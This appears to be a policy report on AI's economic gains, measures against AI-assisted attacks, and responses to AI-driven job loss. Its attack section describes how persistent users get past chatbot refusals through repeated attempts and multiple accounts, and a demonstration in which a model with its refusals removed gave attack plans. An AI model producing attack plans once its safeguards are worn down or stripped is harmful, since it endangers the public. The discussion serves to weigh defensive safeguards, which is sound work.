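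AI's productivity gain so far is small, and economists dispute its size. Jason Furman, a former White House economist, estimated in July that AI had added about half a percentage point to US productivity in total since 2019. He expects productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, according to Feng (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*. The economist Ilian Mihov told Feng that total factor productivity had fallen in 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the recent pickup in productivity to causes that predate generative AI, though they think large effects are likely later.

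Analysts should keep this gain separate from the investment boom. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates that data centres and the accompanying rise in share prices have raised US GDP by about 0.6%. This increase comes from extra spending, which could reverse if share prices fall. The spending also pushes up interest rates, which reduces investment elsewhere, such as in housing. A measure that slowed data-centre construction would give up some of that spending, but not 0.6% of GDP in lasting productivity.

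### Benefits that GDP misses

One of the best-documented benefits of AI is in health. In the MASAI trial, Gommers and colleagues randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each scan. The AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the standard group. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group.

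The extra 76 cancers are too many to be explained by chance, but they don't show how many lives AI saved, because some of those cancers might never have caused harm. The trial also took place in one country with experienced radiologists, so its results may not hold elsewhere. Cancers that appeared between screenings fell from 93 to 82, but chance could easily explain that difference. Even so, finding more cancers with far less work is a large benefit.

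GDP would capture little of the benefit of earlier treatment. If earlier treatment is cheaper, it could even lower GDP, because hospitals would sell less care. An analyst has to add the value of longer lives separately, using the same value of a statistical life as for deaths from terrorism.

The trial also shows why the benefits lost under a measure depend on what it restricts. A rule about chatbots' answers on weapons would sacrifice none of this benefit, because a specialised system reads the scans, but requiring years of new testing for all medical AI could sacrifice a great deal.

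GDP also largely omits the time people save by using AI at home and the pleasure they get from free or cheap products. Reimers and Waldfogel found that new book releases tripled between 2022 and 2025. Average quality fell, but they estimate that the value readers get from books beyond what they pay could eventually rise by 25% to 50%. Carollo and colleagues cite the resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as an example of AI speeding up research. Proving a theorem adds almost nothing to GDP at the time, even if engineers rely on it decades later.

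Leaving some effects out of the count makes AI look more beneficial than it is. In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those who learned without it. If that happens widely, workers are producing some of today's output in ways that will leave them less skilled.

### The cost of delay

Suppose AI adds 0.5 percentage points a year to growth in a $30 trillion economy. It then adds 0.125% to output each quarter. If a government holds back the whole stream of AI improvements for a quarter, the economy stays a quarter behind where it would have been, and output is 0.125% lower:

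0.5% × ¼ × $30 trillion = $37.5 billion a year

The delay costs $37.5 billion for each year the lag lasts, so the total is about $75 billion if developers and employers catch up after two years and $375 billion, before discounting, if they take ten. To justify the annual cost on security grounds alone, the delay would have to prevent one attack every 3.7 years that would have killed 10,000 people.

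The calculation is only as good as the forecast behind it:

| Forecast of AI's effect on productivity growth | Points a year | Yearly cost of a one-quarter lag |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | $5 billion |
| Congressional Budget Office | 0.1 | $7.5 billion |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial scenario | 0.51 | $38 billion |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 | $51 billion |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 2.10 | $158 billion |

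The last figure is probably too low, because in the extreme scenario companies also invest more and GDP rises by more than twice as much as productivity.

Delaying one model costs far less than delaying all new models, because customers can keep using the old model or switch to a competitor's. They lose only the difference between the new model and the next best one, and only until the new one arrives. Suppose one company's new model accounts for a fifth of the AI progress made in a quarter, and that fifth is worth $7.5 billion a year. If customers can get two-thirds of that improvement elsewhere, they lose $2.5 billion a year, or $625 million over a three-month delay.

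A delay gives up more if the model can do something that no other model can. If it would lead to a treatment that saves 1,000 lives a year, delaying the treatment by three months would lose about 250 lives, or $3.4 billion at the official value of a life. Delays also add up if every model's release is delayed by three months and its developer can't start the next model until the wait is over. After four models, the economy is a year behind, which costs $150 billion a year. If the developer can work on the next model during the wait, the lag stays at three months.

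Amodei proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Such a wait could have some of this cumulative effect, and the size of the effect would depend on how much slower researchers are without the new model. The benefit of any delay also needs its own estimate, including any displacement costs it avoids by giving workers more time to adjust.

### Who receives the gains

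The largest forecast gains come with some of the largest harms. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, unemployment reaches nearly 12% by 2030, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). A measure that prevented this by slowing AI could also give up a 32% increase in output. But much of that increase wouldn't go to workers, because labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Suppose the economy would have produced 100 without AI, of which workers would have received 60. In the scenario, it produces 132 and workers receive about 59.

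Wages in cognitive occupations, such as clerical work, end up 11.5% below their path without AI, while wages in other occupations, such as electrical work, end up 34% above it. Standard economic models predict that wages eventually recover, because businesses build more capital and need people to work with it. Korinek (2024) argues in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that this may stop being true if machines can do everything people can, because labour would no longer be scarce.

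Cost-benefit analysis traditionally approves a change if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, which is often the case. In a $30 trillion economy, the modest scenario's 1.6% gain is worth $480 billion a year, over seven times the $64 billion that a million displaced workers might lose in total.

The test doesn't require winners to compensate losers, though, and they rarely do. Millions of customers who each save a few dollars on insurance don't think they owe a laid-off clerk anything, and shareholders with a lot to lose can lobby against a tax. Some losers are also hard to identify, such as graduates employers never hired.

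Governments can use taxes and benefits to compensate people who lose out. Faster growth could provide much of the money, as Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) notes. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) gives a very preliminary estimate that this growth would reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over ten years. But governments that rely on taxing wages will collect less of the gain if it goes mostly to owners of capital. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) therefore considers changing how capital is taxed and owned, as well as supporting laid-off workers.

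If compensation is unlikely, an analyst can use distributional weights, which count a dollar for more when it goes to someone poorer. A common formula is:

weight = (reference income ÷ person's income)^η

The exponent η sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as income rises. With a reference income of $60,000 and η = 1, a dollar counts as $1 for someone on $60,000 and 25 cents for someone on $240,000.

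Suppose the clerk moves from her $60,000 job to one that pays $45,000, while the insurer's owners, who average $240,000, gain $50,000. The unweighted total is a gain of $35,000. Weighting reduces the owners' gain to $12,500 and leaves the clerk's loss at $15,000, so the total becomes a loss of $2,500. At η = 1.4, the value in the since-rescinded 2023 US guidance, the loss is about $7,800. But if the insurer passes the saving on to customers who earn $60,000, the full gain of $35,000 remains. The result therefore depends on how much competition the insurer faces as well as on the software.

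Weights can make a wasteful rule look good. Keeping the clerk in her old job costs the owners $50,000 to save her $15,000, when a tax could pay her the $15,000 and leave them $35,000 better off than under the rule. The case for using weights is therefore strongest when no such payment is likely. US agencies already do something similar for deaths, generally using one average value per life instead of a higher value for richer people. An analyst who values lives equally but counts every dollar of lost wages the same treats the victims of the two harms differently, and should at least show the result with and without weights.

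## Comparing measures against AI-assisted attacks

Someone who plans an attack with AI has to get useful advice from a model, obtain weapons or materials, and reach the target before the police step in. Companies and governments can intervene at each stage, or earlier, before a company releases the model. Safeguards on AI help only if the attacker needs AI, while controls on materials and ordinary police work can help either way.

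No study has measured how much an AI safeguard reduces attacks. The evidence is about intermediate steps, such as how often a model refuses, so any ranking of the measures involves a lot of judgement.

### Testing before release

Testing a new model for dangerous knowledge helps a company decide which safeguards the model needs and whether to release it, but testing does not prevent attacks by itself. The main drawback for lawful users is delay, along with restrictions on models that turn out to be harmless. Tests can also miss abilities that users discover later.

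The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission's examples of these risks include lower barriers to chemical or biological weapons, according to ASIS International. By default, a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

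Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the act are not. A company that signs agrees to:

- define measurable levels of risk for each danger, including at least one level that the model hasn't reached;
- test the model, and give outside evaluators access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards;
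- go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable after allowing a safety margin;
- send the EU's AI Office a report before release, with its reasoning and random samples from its tests;
- monitor the model after release, and restrict or withdraw it if necessary.

Defining the levels in advance partly addresses Mowshowitz's complaint that nobody knows what score would have triggered Anthropic's threshold. But each company chooses its own levels and decides whether its own risks are acceptable, so the code's strictness depends on what the AI Office is able to enforce. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff. They had assumed the rules would cover 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within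 a few years.

### Refusals and users who persist

Refusals and filters work best against people who give up easily. Companies can improve them, since Claude discouraged violence far more often than other chatbots in the CCDH test. But refusals and filters miss harmful requests that look innocent, and they hinder lawful users most in dual-use fields like biology.

Organised users are harder to stop. GAO's investigators kept going after refusals and got their plans within hours, and Boko Haram's factions paid for subscriptions on several platforms. Suppose a company suspends an account after three dangerous requests. A person with one account gets three attempts, while a group with 20 accounts gets 60. If each attempt is independent, the chance of getting at least one dangerous answer is:

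| Attempts | Model refuses 90% of the time | Model refuses 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 27% | 3% |
| 60 | 99.8% | 45% |

Real attempts aren't independent, because users learn from refusals, which raises their chances, but a model may also refuse the same request every time. Even so, the table shows why a high refusal rate is not enough to stop a group. Suspensions limit the number of attempts only if the group can't keep opening accounts, so companies also need to recognise linked accounts and warn each other about the groups they ban.

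Identity checks make new accounts harder to get. A company could require them only for sensitive uses, such as advanced work on pathogens, and the EU code lists access for vetted users among its examples of safeguards. Checks would do little against an insider with a good reason for access, and the driver in the Las Vegas explosion, a serving soldier, would probably have passed most of them. They also burden students, small firms and anyone who doesn't want a company to hold their identity documents. There is no direct evidence yet that identity checks prevent attacks, though they should slow down a group that needs many accounts.

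### Reports to police and false alarms

A company can also look for signs of planning across a user's conversations and alert the police. Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI banned the suspect's account but didn't report it to the police, which suggests that companies should report much more.

Detection is difficult because almost nobody is planning an attack. Suppose ten of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning one, and a detector is 99% accurate: it flags 99% of the planners and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will probably flag all ten planners, along with about 1 million innocent people, so only about one alert in 100,000 is correct.

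If the police spend $1,000 checking each alert, finding one planner costs about $100 million. At the official value of a life, that is worthwhile only if finding a planner saves more than seven lives on average, before counting any harm to the innocent people checked. Most plots fail or kill fewer people than that.

More tests would help, but their mistakes are usually related. A crime novelist who triggers the first test will probably trigger the others too. If the mistakes were unrelated, a second test that is also 99% accurate would cut the false alerts to 10,000, and a third would cut them to 100. About one alert in eleven would then be correct, and finding a planner would cost about $11,000. For comparison, about 10% of terrorism stop-and-searches in London lead to an arrest, according to *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (2025), a report by Jonathan Hall, then the UK's independent reviewer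 of terrorism legislation.

The same 99% accurate test works better on a smaller group of users who already look suspicious. Suppose a company's staff have banned 1,000 accounts for apparent plans of violence, and one in 100 of these users is planning an attack. The test would flag about ten planners and ten others, so half of the alerts would be correct. This favours requiring companies to report accounts that trained staff have reviewed and consider a serious threat, rather than automatically reporting everyone whom software flags. Such a requirement would still miss planners who write nothing alarming.

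False alarms can do lasting harm. In the UK, possessing information that is useful to terrorists can be a crime even without intent to use it, as Hall explains, so a police visit to a curious teenager could end in a prosecution. People with violent thoughts might also stop discussing them with a chatbot that would have talked them out of acting. Monitoring conversations also requires a company to keep and examine messages that its users may consider private.

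There is little public evidence on how often reports from AI companies have stopped attacks. A GAO review may provide some. MeriTalk reports that GAO has accepted Pfluger's request for the review, which covers, among other things, how agencies work with technology companies to disrupt extremists' use of AI.

### Open-weight models

Measures that rely on accounts don't work once someone has downloaded a model. The developer can't see what the user asks, suspend the user or restore safeguards that someone has removed.

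*House lawmakers get a chilling demo of 'jailbroken' AI* (Nickel, 2026) describes a demonstration that researchers funded by the Department of Homeland Security gave to members of Congress in April 2026. The researchers had asked two models to plan an attack on a public celebration in Washington. The model with safeguards refused, while one with its refusals disabled gave step-by-step instructions. The researchers also found that extremists are increasingly turning to models without refusals. The demonstration shows that someone refused by a leading chatbot could still get instructions from another model, though it doesn't show that the plan would have worked.

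Open-weight models reduce the value of safeguards on other models. If a filter blocks 80% of attackers, but half of those find an open-weight model that is just as helpful, the filter denies help to only 40% of attackers. Safeguards lose less value if the open-weight model is less helpful, or if attackers don't know how to run one.

A government could restrict the release of model weights, but it is probably too late for this to prevent small attacks. In Tech Against Terrorism's test, 15 models gave dangerous answers that went beyond public information. At least 11 of them were open-weight, since only four of the models tested were not. A ban on new releases would leave those open-weight models in circulation, and a ban in one country wouldn't stop developers elsewhere.

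The case for restrictions is stronger for biological weapons, where future models may offer help that no current downloadable model can. A developer can hold back such a model and release it later, but it can't recall the model after release, even though the EU code lists recall among the steps a company may have to take. Samwald and colleagues propose the alternative of withholding the weights at first and widening access gradually as evidence comes in.

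Restricting open-weight models would sacrifice substantial benefits. A hospital can run such a model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company, researchers can examine its inner workings, and small firms can adapt it cheaply. Restricting only models that exceed a threshold in tests of biological-weapons capability would preserve most of these benefits.

Developers can also remove dangerous material from a model's training data, so that the model reveals less if someone removes its refusals. This is more durable than relying on refusals, but it could make the model less useful to biologists, and a determined user might supply some of the missing material. Websites that host models could take down versions advertised as free of safeguards. That would make these versions harder to find, but it wouldn't affect the copies people already have.

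The remaining option is to use the time before open-weight models catch up. If an open-weight model matches today's best model in a year, safeguards on today's model delay misuse of its capabilities by a year. That delay is more useful if governments spend it strengthening controls that don't depend on AI companies.

### Materials and police work

Even with excellent advice, an attacker needs materials, and someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence may have to order DNA from a company that makes it. The company can compare the order with known dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate reason. This burdens most customers very little, though laboratories that study pathogens may face delays. Screening misses orders from suppliers that don't take part, people who already have access to a dangerous sample, and threats that nobody has listed. Screening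 would still apply to attackers who use open-weight models, but biological attacks are too rare to show whether it prevents them.

Controls on explosive precursors, ordinary products that people can turn into explosives, work in a similar way. After the Manchester Arena bombing of 2017, the UK placed new duties on sellers of precursors and poisons. These controls can inconvenience farmers, gardeners and shopkeepers, and they don't prevent attacks with knives, vehicles or guns. But a seller's report of a suspicious purchase is likely to be more useful to the police than an alert about a conversation, because far fewer people buy these products than discuss violence with a chatbot.

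Ordinary counterterrorism has the best record of these measures. British authorities disrupted 39 late-stage plots between March 2017 and the summer of 2023, about six a year. In the EU in 2024, attackers completed 34 attacks and the authorities foiled 19, according to *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* (Hall, 2026). These figures don't show how many lives the police saved, because some of the foiled plots would have failed anyway. Police work is weakest against people who act alone and prepare quickly, and a chatbot could make it easier to do both.

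More policing is expensive, and Hall warns that exceptional measures against terrorism may spread to general crime or become "irreversibly embedded". He is also unconvinced by a British law, due to take effect in 2027, requiring venues for 200 or more people to prepare for attacks. Such measures could reduce deaths at the last stage of an attack, but thousands of owners have to pay for them at places no terrorist will ever target.

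### Bills and proposed offences

The Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, a bill before the US Congress, would improve the evidence on this threat without restricting anyone's use of AI. The Secretary of Homeland Security would assess terrorists' use of generative AI once a year for five years, including incidents from the previous year, according to PolicySoup's summary (2025). The House passed the bill by voice vote on November 19, 2025 (Plural Policy, 2025), and it went to the Senate's homeland security committee the next day.

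Senators Rick Scott and Cynthia Lummis introduced a related bill on June 11, 2026, and it went to the same committee. By September, LegiScan's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2026) listed no further action on it, and the House bill hadn't advanced either. Both will expire if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. The assessments would be cheap, but to show whether chatbots help terrorists, officials would also have to examine plots that didn't involve AI.

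Hall concluded that British law already covers people who use AI to plan attacks. Preparing an act of terrorism is a crime whatever tools the person uses, and so is building a model intending to help terrorists. He considers the makers of general-purpose models too remote from any attack to be liable under terrorism law, and compares them to knife manufacturers. He takes the same view of people who remove a model's safeguards, unless they do it specifically to produce terrorist content. Someone who publishes an unrestricted model for general use would therefore probably not be liable.

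Hall's preferred new offence, modelled on Britain's law against hacking tools, would cover making or supplying a program specifically designed to stir up hatred on grounds of race, religion or sexuality. Prosecutors could prove this more easily than they could prove that someone had designed a program to produce terrorist content, which the law defines narrowly. But Hall knew of no chatbots designed to radicalise people, and few extremists need one when general-purpose models are available. The offence would probably do little to prevent either attack scenario. The home secretary, Mahmood, agreed in her *Response to the 2023 annual report* (December 2025) to consider his recommendation as part of wider plans for AI legislation.

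Another of Hall's proposals, an offence of planning a mass-casualty attack without a terrorist motive, could matter more. He suggested it in his *Independent Review on Classification of Extreme Violence Used in Southport Attack* (2025), after a teenager murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport in 2024. Several of the best-known cases involving chatbots are school attacks with no clear ideology. If an AI company reported a plan for such an attack, the police could use the offence to intervene early without having to prove a political cause.

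Hall also criticised a plan to let ministers change Britain's online safety law by regulation to deal with AI. In *Round 2* (2026), a note published in March, he explained that Parliament could accept or reject each change but not amend it. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law in April and gives ministers power to make regulations on illegal AI-generated content, according to a guide by the law firm Clyde & Co. Ministers can both make and correct a bad regulation faster than a bad statute. Hall's term ended in November 2026, so his successor, Rupert Jones, will have to judge how they use the power.

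### A ranking for additional effort

The ranking below compares what the next dollar or hour of effort would achieve. Ordinary counterterrorism has stopped the most attacks, but it does not come first because governments already spend heavily on it. Measures against large attacks rank higher because they need to prevent very few attacks to justify their cost. Precursor controls and police reports would rank higher for someone who thinks an engineered pandemic is extremely unlikely.

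| Rank | Measure | Harm addressed | Cost to lawful users | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Screening DNA orders | Large attacks | Low; delays for some laboratories | Easy to change |
| 2 | Testing before release | Mainly large attacks | Low to moderate; delays | Easy to change |
| 3 | Refusals and filters | Both, mainly from unskilled individuals | Low for attack plans, moderate in biology | Easy to change |
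| 4 | Holding back weights above a biological-weapons threshold | Large attacks | Moderate; less private use and research | Developers can release later but can't undo a release |
| 5 | Reports to police after human review | Mainly small attacks | Moderate; lost privacy and some false alarms | Easy to end, but harm to innocent people may last |
| 6 | Identity checks for sensitive uses | Mainly large attacks | Moderate; some students and small firms lose access | Easy to end, but leaked data stays public |
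| 7 | Stricter controls on explosive precursors | Small attacks | Moderate; paperwork for farms and shops | Easy to change |
| 8 | More ordinary counterterrorism | Both, mainly small attacks | High; taxes and intrusive powers | Powers often outlast the threat |
| 9 | A ban on releasing any capable model's weights | Large attacks; too late for most small ones | Very high | Possible to lift, but lost research takes time to recover |
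| 10 | Automatic police reports on every flagged user | Mainly small attacks | Very high; about 100,000 false alerts per planner in the example | Easy to end, but harm to innocent people may last |

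## Comparing measures against abrupt job loss

Safeguards on AI are meant to prevent an attack. Most measures against job loss are designed to spread the cuts over more years or make them less damaging, not to prevent them all. In its June 2026 framework, Brookings sorts the proposals into four groups. "Brakes" slow automation, "steers" encourage employers and workers to make choices that leave fewer jobs at risk, "buffers" cushion the losses, and "shifts" change the role of paid work or who receives the gains from AI. Brookings wants some of all four, but a government with limited money has to compare them.

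A fair comparison covers two futures. In one, AI pushes unemployment above 10% by the end of 2031. In the other, AI spreads gradually and unemployment stays near today's 4.0%. Nobody knows which is coming, so it is risky to adopt a measure that would help in the first but be ruinous in the second.

### Slowing automation

American states have passed a few laws limiting automation, mostly narrow ones. In 2025, Illinois prohibited using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. A 2024 California law requires human judgement when algorithms help decide matters such as health insurance benefits, and several other states have passed versions of it. Some of these laws are meant to protect patients and consumers as well as jobs. They would do little against abrupt job loss because they cover relatively few workers and don't cover, for example, the clerks who answer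 an insurer's letters.

A tax on automation would reach the clerks. *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax* (Santens, 2026) describes a paper by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas in which companies automate to keep up with their rivals, even when they know the result will hurt them all. Falk and Tsoukalas propose a Pigovian tax, which charges a company for the harm its decision does to others.

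Levy Yeyati's model gives a rough idea of that harm. Displacing one more worker at the peak of a slump costs other job seekers 1.29 years of average earnings, or about $77,000 if earnings average $60,000. The insurer saves $50,000 a year by replacing a clerk with software, so under a permanent tax of $77,000 the software would take about 19 months longer to pay for itself. A tax that the insurer expects to end in a year would be more effective, because by waiting the insurer would give up $50,000 in savings but avoid $77,000 in tax.

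When jobs are plentiful, a displaced clerk does little harm to other job seekers, so the right tax is close to zero. Keeping the tax high would give up productivity gains for little benefit. Even a well-timed tax would be hard to enforce, because the insurer could call the dismissals a reorganisation, or wait for clerks to leave and not replace them.

### Steering employers and workers

In *Building pro-worker AI* (2026), Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson define pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable. They want the government to encourage such technologies through its purchasing and by changing the tax code, which favours spending on machines over spending on workers.

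Changing the tax code would probably save fewer jobs than its supporters hope. Dynan and colleagues calculate that abolishing payroll taxes would make workers about 15% cheaper to employ. For the insurer, the cost of a clerk would fall from $60,000 to $51,000, but the software would still cost $10,000. The tax cut would change an employer's decision only if the machine costs at least 85% as much as the worker does now. It would also go to every employer, including those with no plans to automate.

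Steering workers into nursing and the skilled trades looks better, because the United States is short of workers in both and training more would be useful even if the shock never came. But training takes too long to help many people once the shock has begun, and Brookings warns that these careers aren't "future-proof."

### Unemployment insurance

The simplest buffer against abrupt job loss is unemployment insurance. In The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, the economist Martha Gimbel points out that all 50 states already have it and that it responds automatically to many kinds of shock. Laid-off workers generally receive about half of their former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. They don't have to prove that AI caused their job loss.

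Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* cites an official finding from 2022 that almost 75% of unemployed people who were potentially eligible for unemployment insurance hadn't applied. Some would have been turned down, but others were confused by the rules or put off by the paperwork, so simplifying applications would help in both futures. It wouldn't help school-leavers, who generally can't claim, or a translator who needs more than six months to move into a new occupation.

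Longer benefits raise the problem of moral hazard, where people take less care to avoid a loss that someone else will pay for. Dynan and colleagues cite evidence that unemployed people search harder and accept lower wages as their benefits run out. In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, Solon and Gramm argue that safety nets have failed before and could leave millions of workers idle.

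This objection is much weaker when jobs are scarce. If ten people want the same vacancy and one searches less hard, another takes it, and employment hardly changes. Landais, Michaillat and Saez likewise find that the best level of benefits is higher when jobs are scarce. So moral hazard is a good argument against making very long benefits permanent, but a weaker one against extending them in a slump.

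### Wage insurance and transition insurance

Unemployment insurance stops when a displaced worker takes a job, even if the new job pays far less than the old one. Wage insurance then makes up part of the difference. The United States offered it to some workers aged 50 and over through Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a programme for people who lost their jobs because of international trade. TAA paid half the gap between old and new wages for up to two years. Workers laid off after June 2022 can't get it, because Congress let the programme's authorisation lapse.

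Robert Litan, an economist at Brookings, has supported this kind of insurance for decades. *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring* (Brainard, Warren and Litan, 2005) proposed wage insurance as a response to structural changes "of whatever form", including technological change. Litan now sets out and costs a plan to protect workers from disruption caused by AI in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*.

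The cost of such insurance depends on who qualifies and what it pays. For example, a version could use TAA's formula without a cap and cover anyone laid off after three years with an employer. A clerk who moved from a $60,000 job to a $45,000 one would get $7,500 a year for two years, or $15,000 in total. If a million people a year qualified for that much, the insurance would cost $15 billion a year, or about $90 per worker.

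A payment of $15,000 would still leave the clerk bearing most of the loss. Davis and von Wachter estimate that workers displaced when unemployment is below 5% lose about $64,000 each over twenty years, and that those displaced in a deep slump lose about $169,000. The payment would cover less than a quarter of the first loss and less than a tenth of the second.

Wage insurance encourages people to take a job but gives them less reason to hold out for a better one. If the clerk finds a job at $50,000 instead of $45,000, she would normally gain $5,000 a year, but with wage insurance she gains only $2,500 a year for the first two years. This seems to matter little in practice. Dynan and colleagues cite studies in which eligibility for TAA's wage insurance substantially increased employment and earnings in the short run, while long-run earnings were about the same.

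Limiting the insurance to job losses caused by AI would save money but would be very hard to administer. If a company loses customers in a recession and installs new software in the same month, nobody can say which of its clerks lost their jobs to the software. It would also seem unfair to pay one clerk and refuse a neighbour whose job moved abroad. Dynan and colleagues suggest a compromise relying on evidence of structural change, such as a mass layoff, falling employment in the occupation or a large drop in pay. Officials can check these without deciding what caused them.

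### The record of retraining

Retraining has a mixed record, though politicians of both parties like it. Equitable Growth (2026) judges that past American efforts to help people through economic change were largely unsuccessful, especially when trade caused the change. Brookings adds that the United States spends little on training and gets a poor return.

Estimates of the effects of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) can depend heavily on the method used. In a 2012 evaluation for the Department of Labor, Schochet and colleagues compared participants with similar displaced workers. After four years, participants earned about $3,300 a year less, and the programme's costs to society exceeded its benefits by about $54,000 per participant. Benjamin Hyman instead used differences in leniency among the officials who decided applications, and found that workers whose applications succeeded earned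 about $50,000 more in total over the following ten years.

Hyman's result deserves more weight because the official who handled each application was assigned almost at random, whereas people who choose to retrain may differ from those who don't in ways the data don't capture. Four years is also a short time to recover the wages lost while studying. But even in Hyman's study, the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of the decade, perhaps because technology kept changing which skills employers wanted. If AI changes them faster, the gain could fade sooner.

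Some newer programmes do better. They screen applicants, then train them for industries in which local employers are hiring. Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of such programmes and found that they raised earnings by roughly 12% to 34%. The participants were mostly low-paid people who had passed the screening, so a 55-year-old clerk who once earned $60,000 might gain less.

Even good retraining also depends on vacancies. If 100 displaced clerks train for 60 openings, at least 40 will not get one of those jobs. Retraining is therefore a sensible response to gradual job loss but a poor main defence against abrupt job loss, in which millions of people would need new work at once.

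### What happens to tax revenue

Most buffers and shifts need public money, and AI could make that money harder to raise. Dynan and colleagues compare four scenarios with official projections that US federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Workers | Who receives the extra income | Federal debt after 30 years, compared with projections |
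|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared growth | 0.5 points | No change | Everyone, in proportion | 39% of GDP lower |
| Rising inequality | 0.5 points | No change | The richest fifth | 49% of GDP lower |
| Jobs lost and created | 0.5 points | 2% fewer | The richest fifth | 49% of GDP lower |
| Income moves to capital | 1 point | 6% fewer | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 49% of GDP lower |

AI adds twice as much to yearly productivity growth in the last scenario as in the one above it, yet debt falls by the same amount, because the government collects less tax on profits than on wages. Households in the richest fifth pay an average of 25.9% of their income in federal tax, but Dynan and colleagues assume a rate of only 15% on the extra income from capital. They assume that half of this income is ordinary returns on new investment, taxed at about 10%, and half is income from existing assets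 and unusually high profits, taxed at about 28%. The average is 19%, which they lower to 15% to allow for evasion. If the extra income went to both labour and capital, debt would fall by 94% of GDP instead of 49%.

So a country can grow much richer through AI without its government having much more to spend on the people who lose out. Debt may also fall less than the shared-growth scenario projects. In that scenario, 30 of the 39 points of debt reduction come from public spending growing more slowly than the economy, but Congress has usually kept much of that spending roughly stable as a share of GDP.

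These scenarios unfold over ten to thirty years, so they understate the difficulty of an abrupt shock. Revenue from taxes on wages would fall within months, but the extra profits might take years to arrive, and investors can put off paying tax on rising share prices until they sell. A government would therefore have to borrow to pay for buffers at first, even if it later raised taxes on capital. Those higher taxes would eventually raise more money, but they would also discourage investment and send some of it abroad.

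### Sharing the gains

A universal basic income would pay everyone a regular sum, including school-leavers and people who have given up looking for work. At $15,000 a year per person, it would cost more than $5 trillion, almost as much as all current federal spending apart from defence and interest, according to Dynan and colleagues. If it replaced existing benefits, a larger share of the money would go to middle-income households and a smaller share to the poor. Gene Sperling, in Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, objects to equal payments on similar grounds and would spend the money on creating jobs and on a basic floor for people who work or contribute in other ways.

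A public wealth fund would own shares in companies and use the returns for everyone's benefit. It would help very little by 2031, because a $1 trillion fund earning 4% would pay each American about $120 a year. The better argument for starting one early is that if most of the gains from AI go to a small group of owners, they may gain enough political power to block any later attempt to share them. Dynan and colleagues think modest purchases now might be reasonable insurance. But if the government borrows to buy the shares, it is betting that they will earn more than its debt costs.

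### Scoring the policies

Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay from Google DeepMind, evaluate eleven economic policies for a world with very capable AI. They use four criteria:

- agency and democratic empowerment
- welfare and resilience
- durability across scenarios
- feasibility and implementation

Durability corresponds to the test of two futures. Agency is the criterion that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis is most likely to leave out. People who live on a payment that politicians can cancel might be comfortable but have very little power, which is one reason to give them shares rather than cheques.

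The criteria can conflict, so averaging scores across them would be misleading. A basic income that scored 5 for welfare and 1 for feasibility would average 3, the same as a mediocre policy that scored 3 on both, even though a legislature would be more likely to pass the mediocre policy. Google sells AI, so its researchers' judgements about measures to slow AI should be checked with particular care.

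A separate DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, uses multiple software agents to assess 24 measures in futures ranging from mild disruption to the end of most human work. It favours a "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax, which tops up low incomes and shrinks gradually as people earn more. With a guarantee of $12,000 and a withdrawal rate of 50%, someone with no earnings gets $12,000, someone who earns $10,000 gets $7,000, and payments stop once earnings reach $24,000. This costs far less than paying everyone the full $12,000. Automated assessments are useful for comparing many options quickly, but they are weak evidence of how people would respond to a real programme.

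The table shows how the main measures perform on the two-futures test, with the best overall first. The order is a judgement, and someone who expects permanent mass unemployment would move the last two rows up.

| Measure | If the shock comes | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Extra benefits that start automatically | Arrive early, but replace only part of the loss | Cost little outside ordinary recessions |
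| Simpler unemployment insurance | More people get paid, and sooner | Still useful to anyone laid off |
| Training tied to local vacancies | Too few vacancies for most people | Can raise participants' earnings |
| Permanent wage insurance | Covers under a tenth of the average loss | About $15 billion a year in the example |
| Temporary automation tax | Could delay some layoffs, but hard to enforce | No cost if it stays off |
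| Payroll tax cut | Saves a job only if the machine costs nearly as much as the worker | A large loss of revenue every year |
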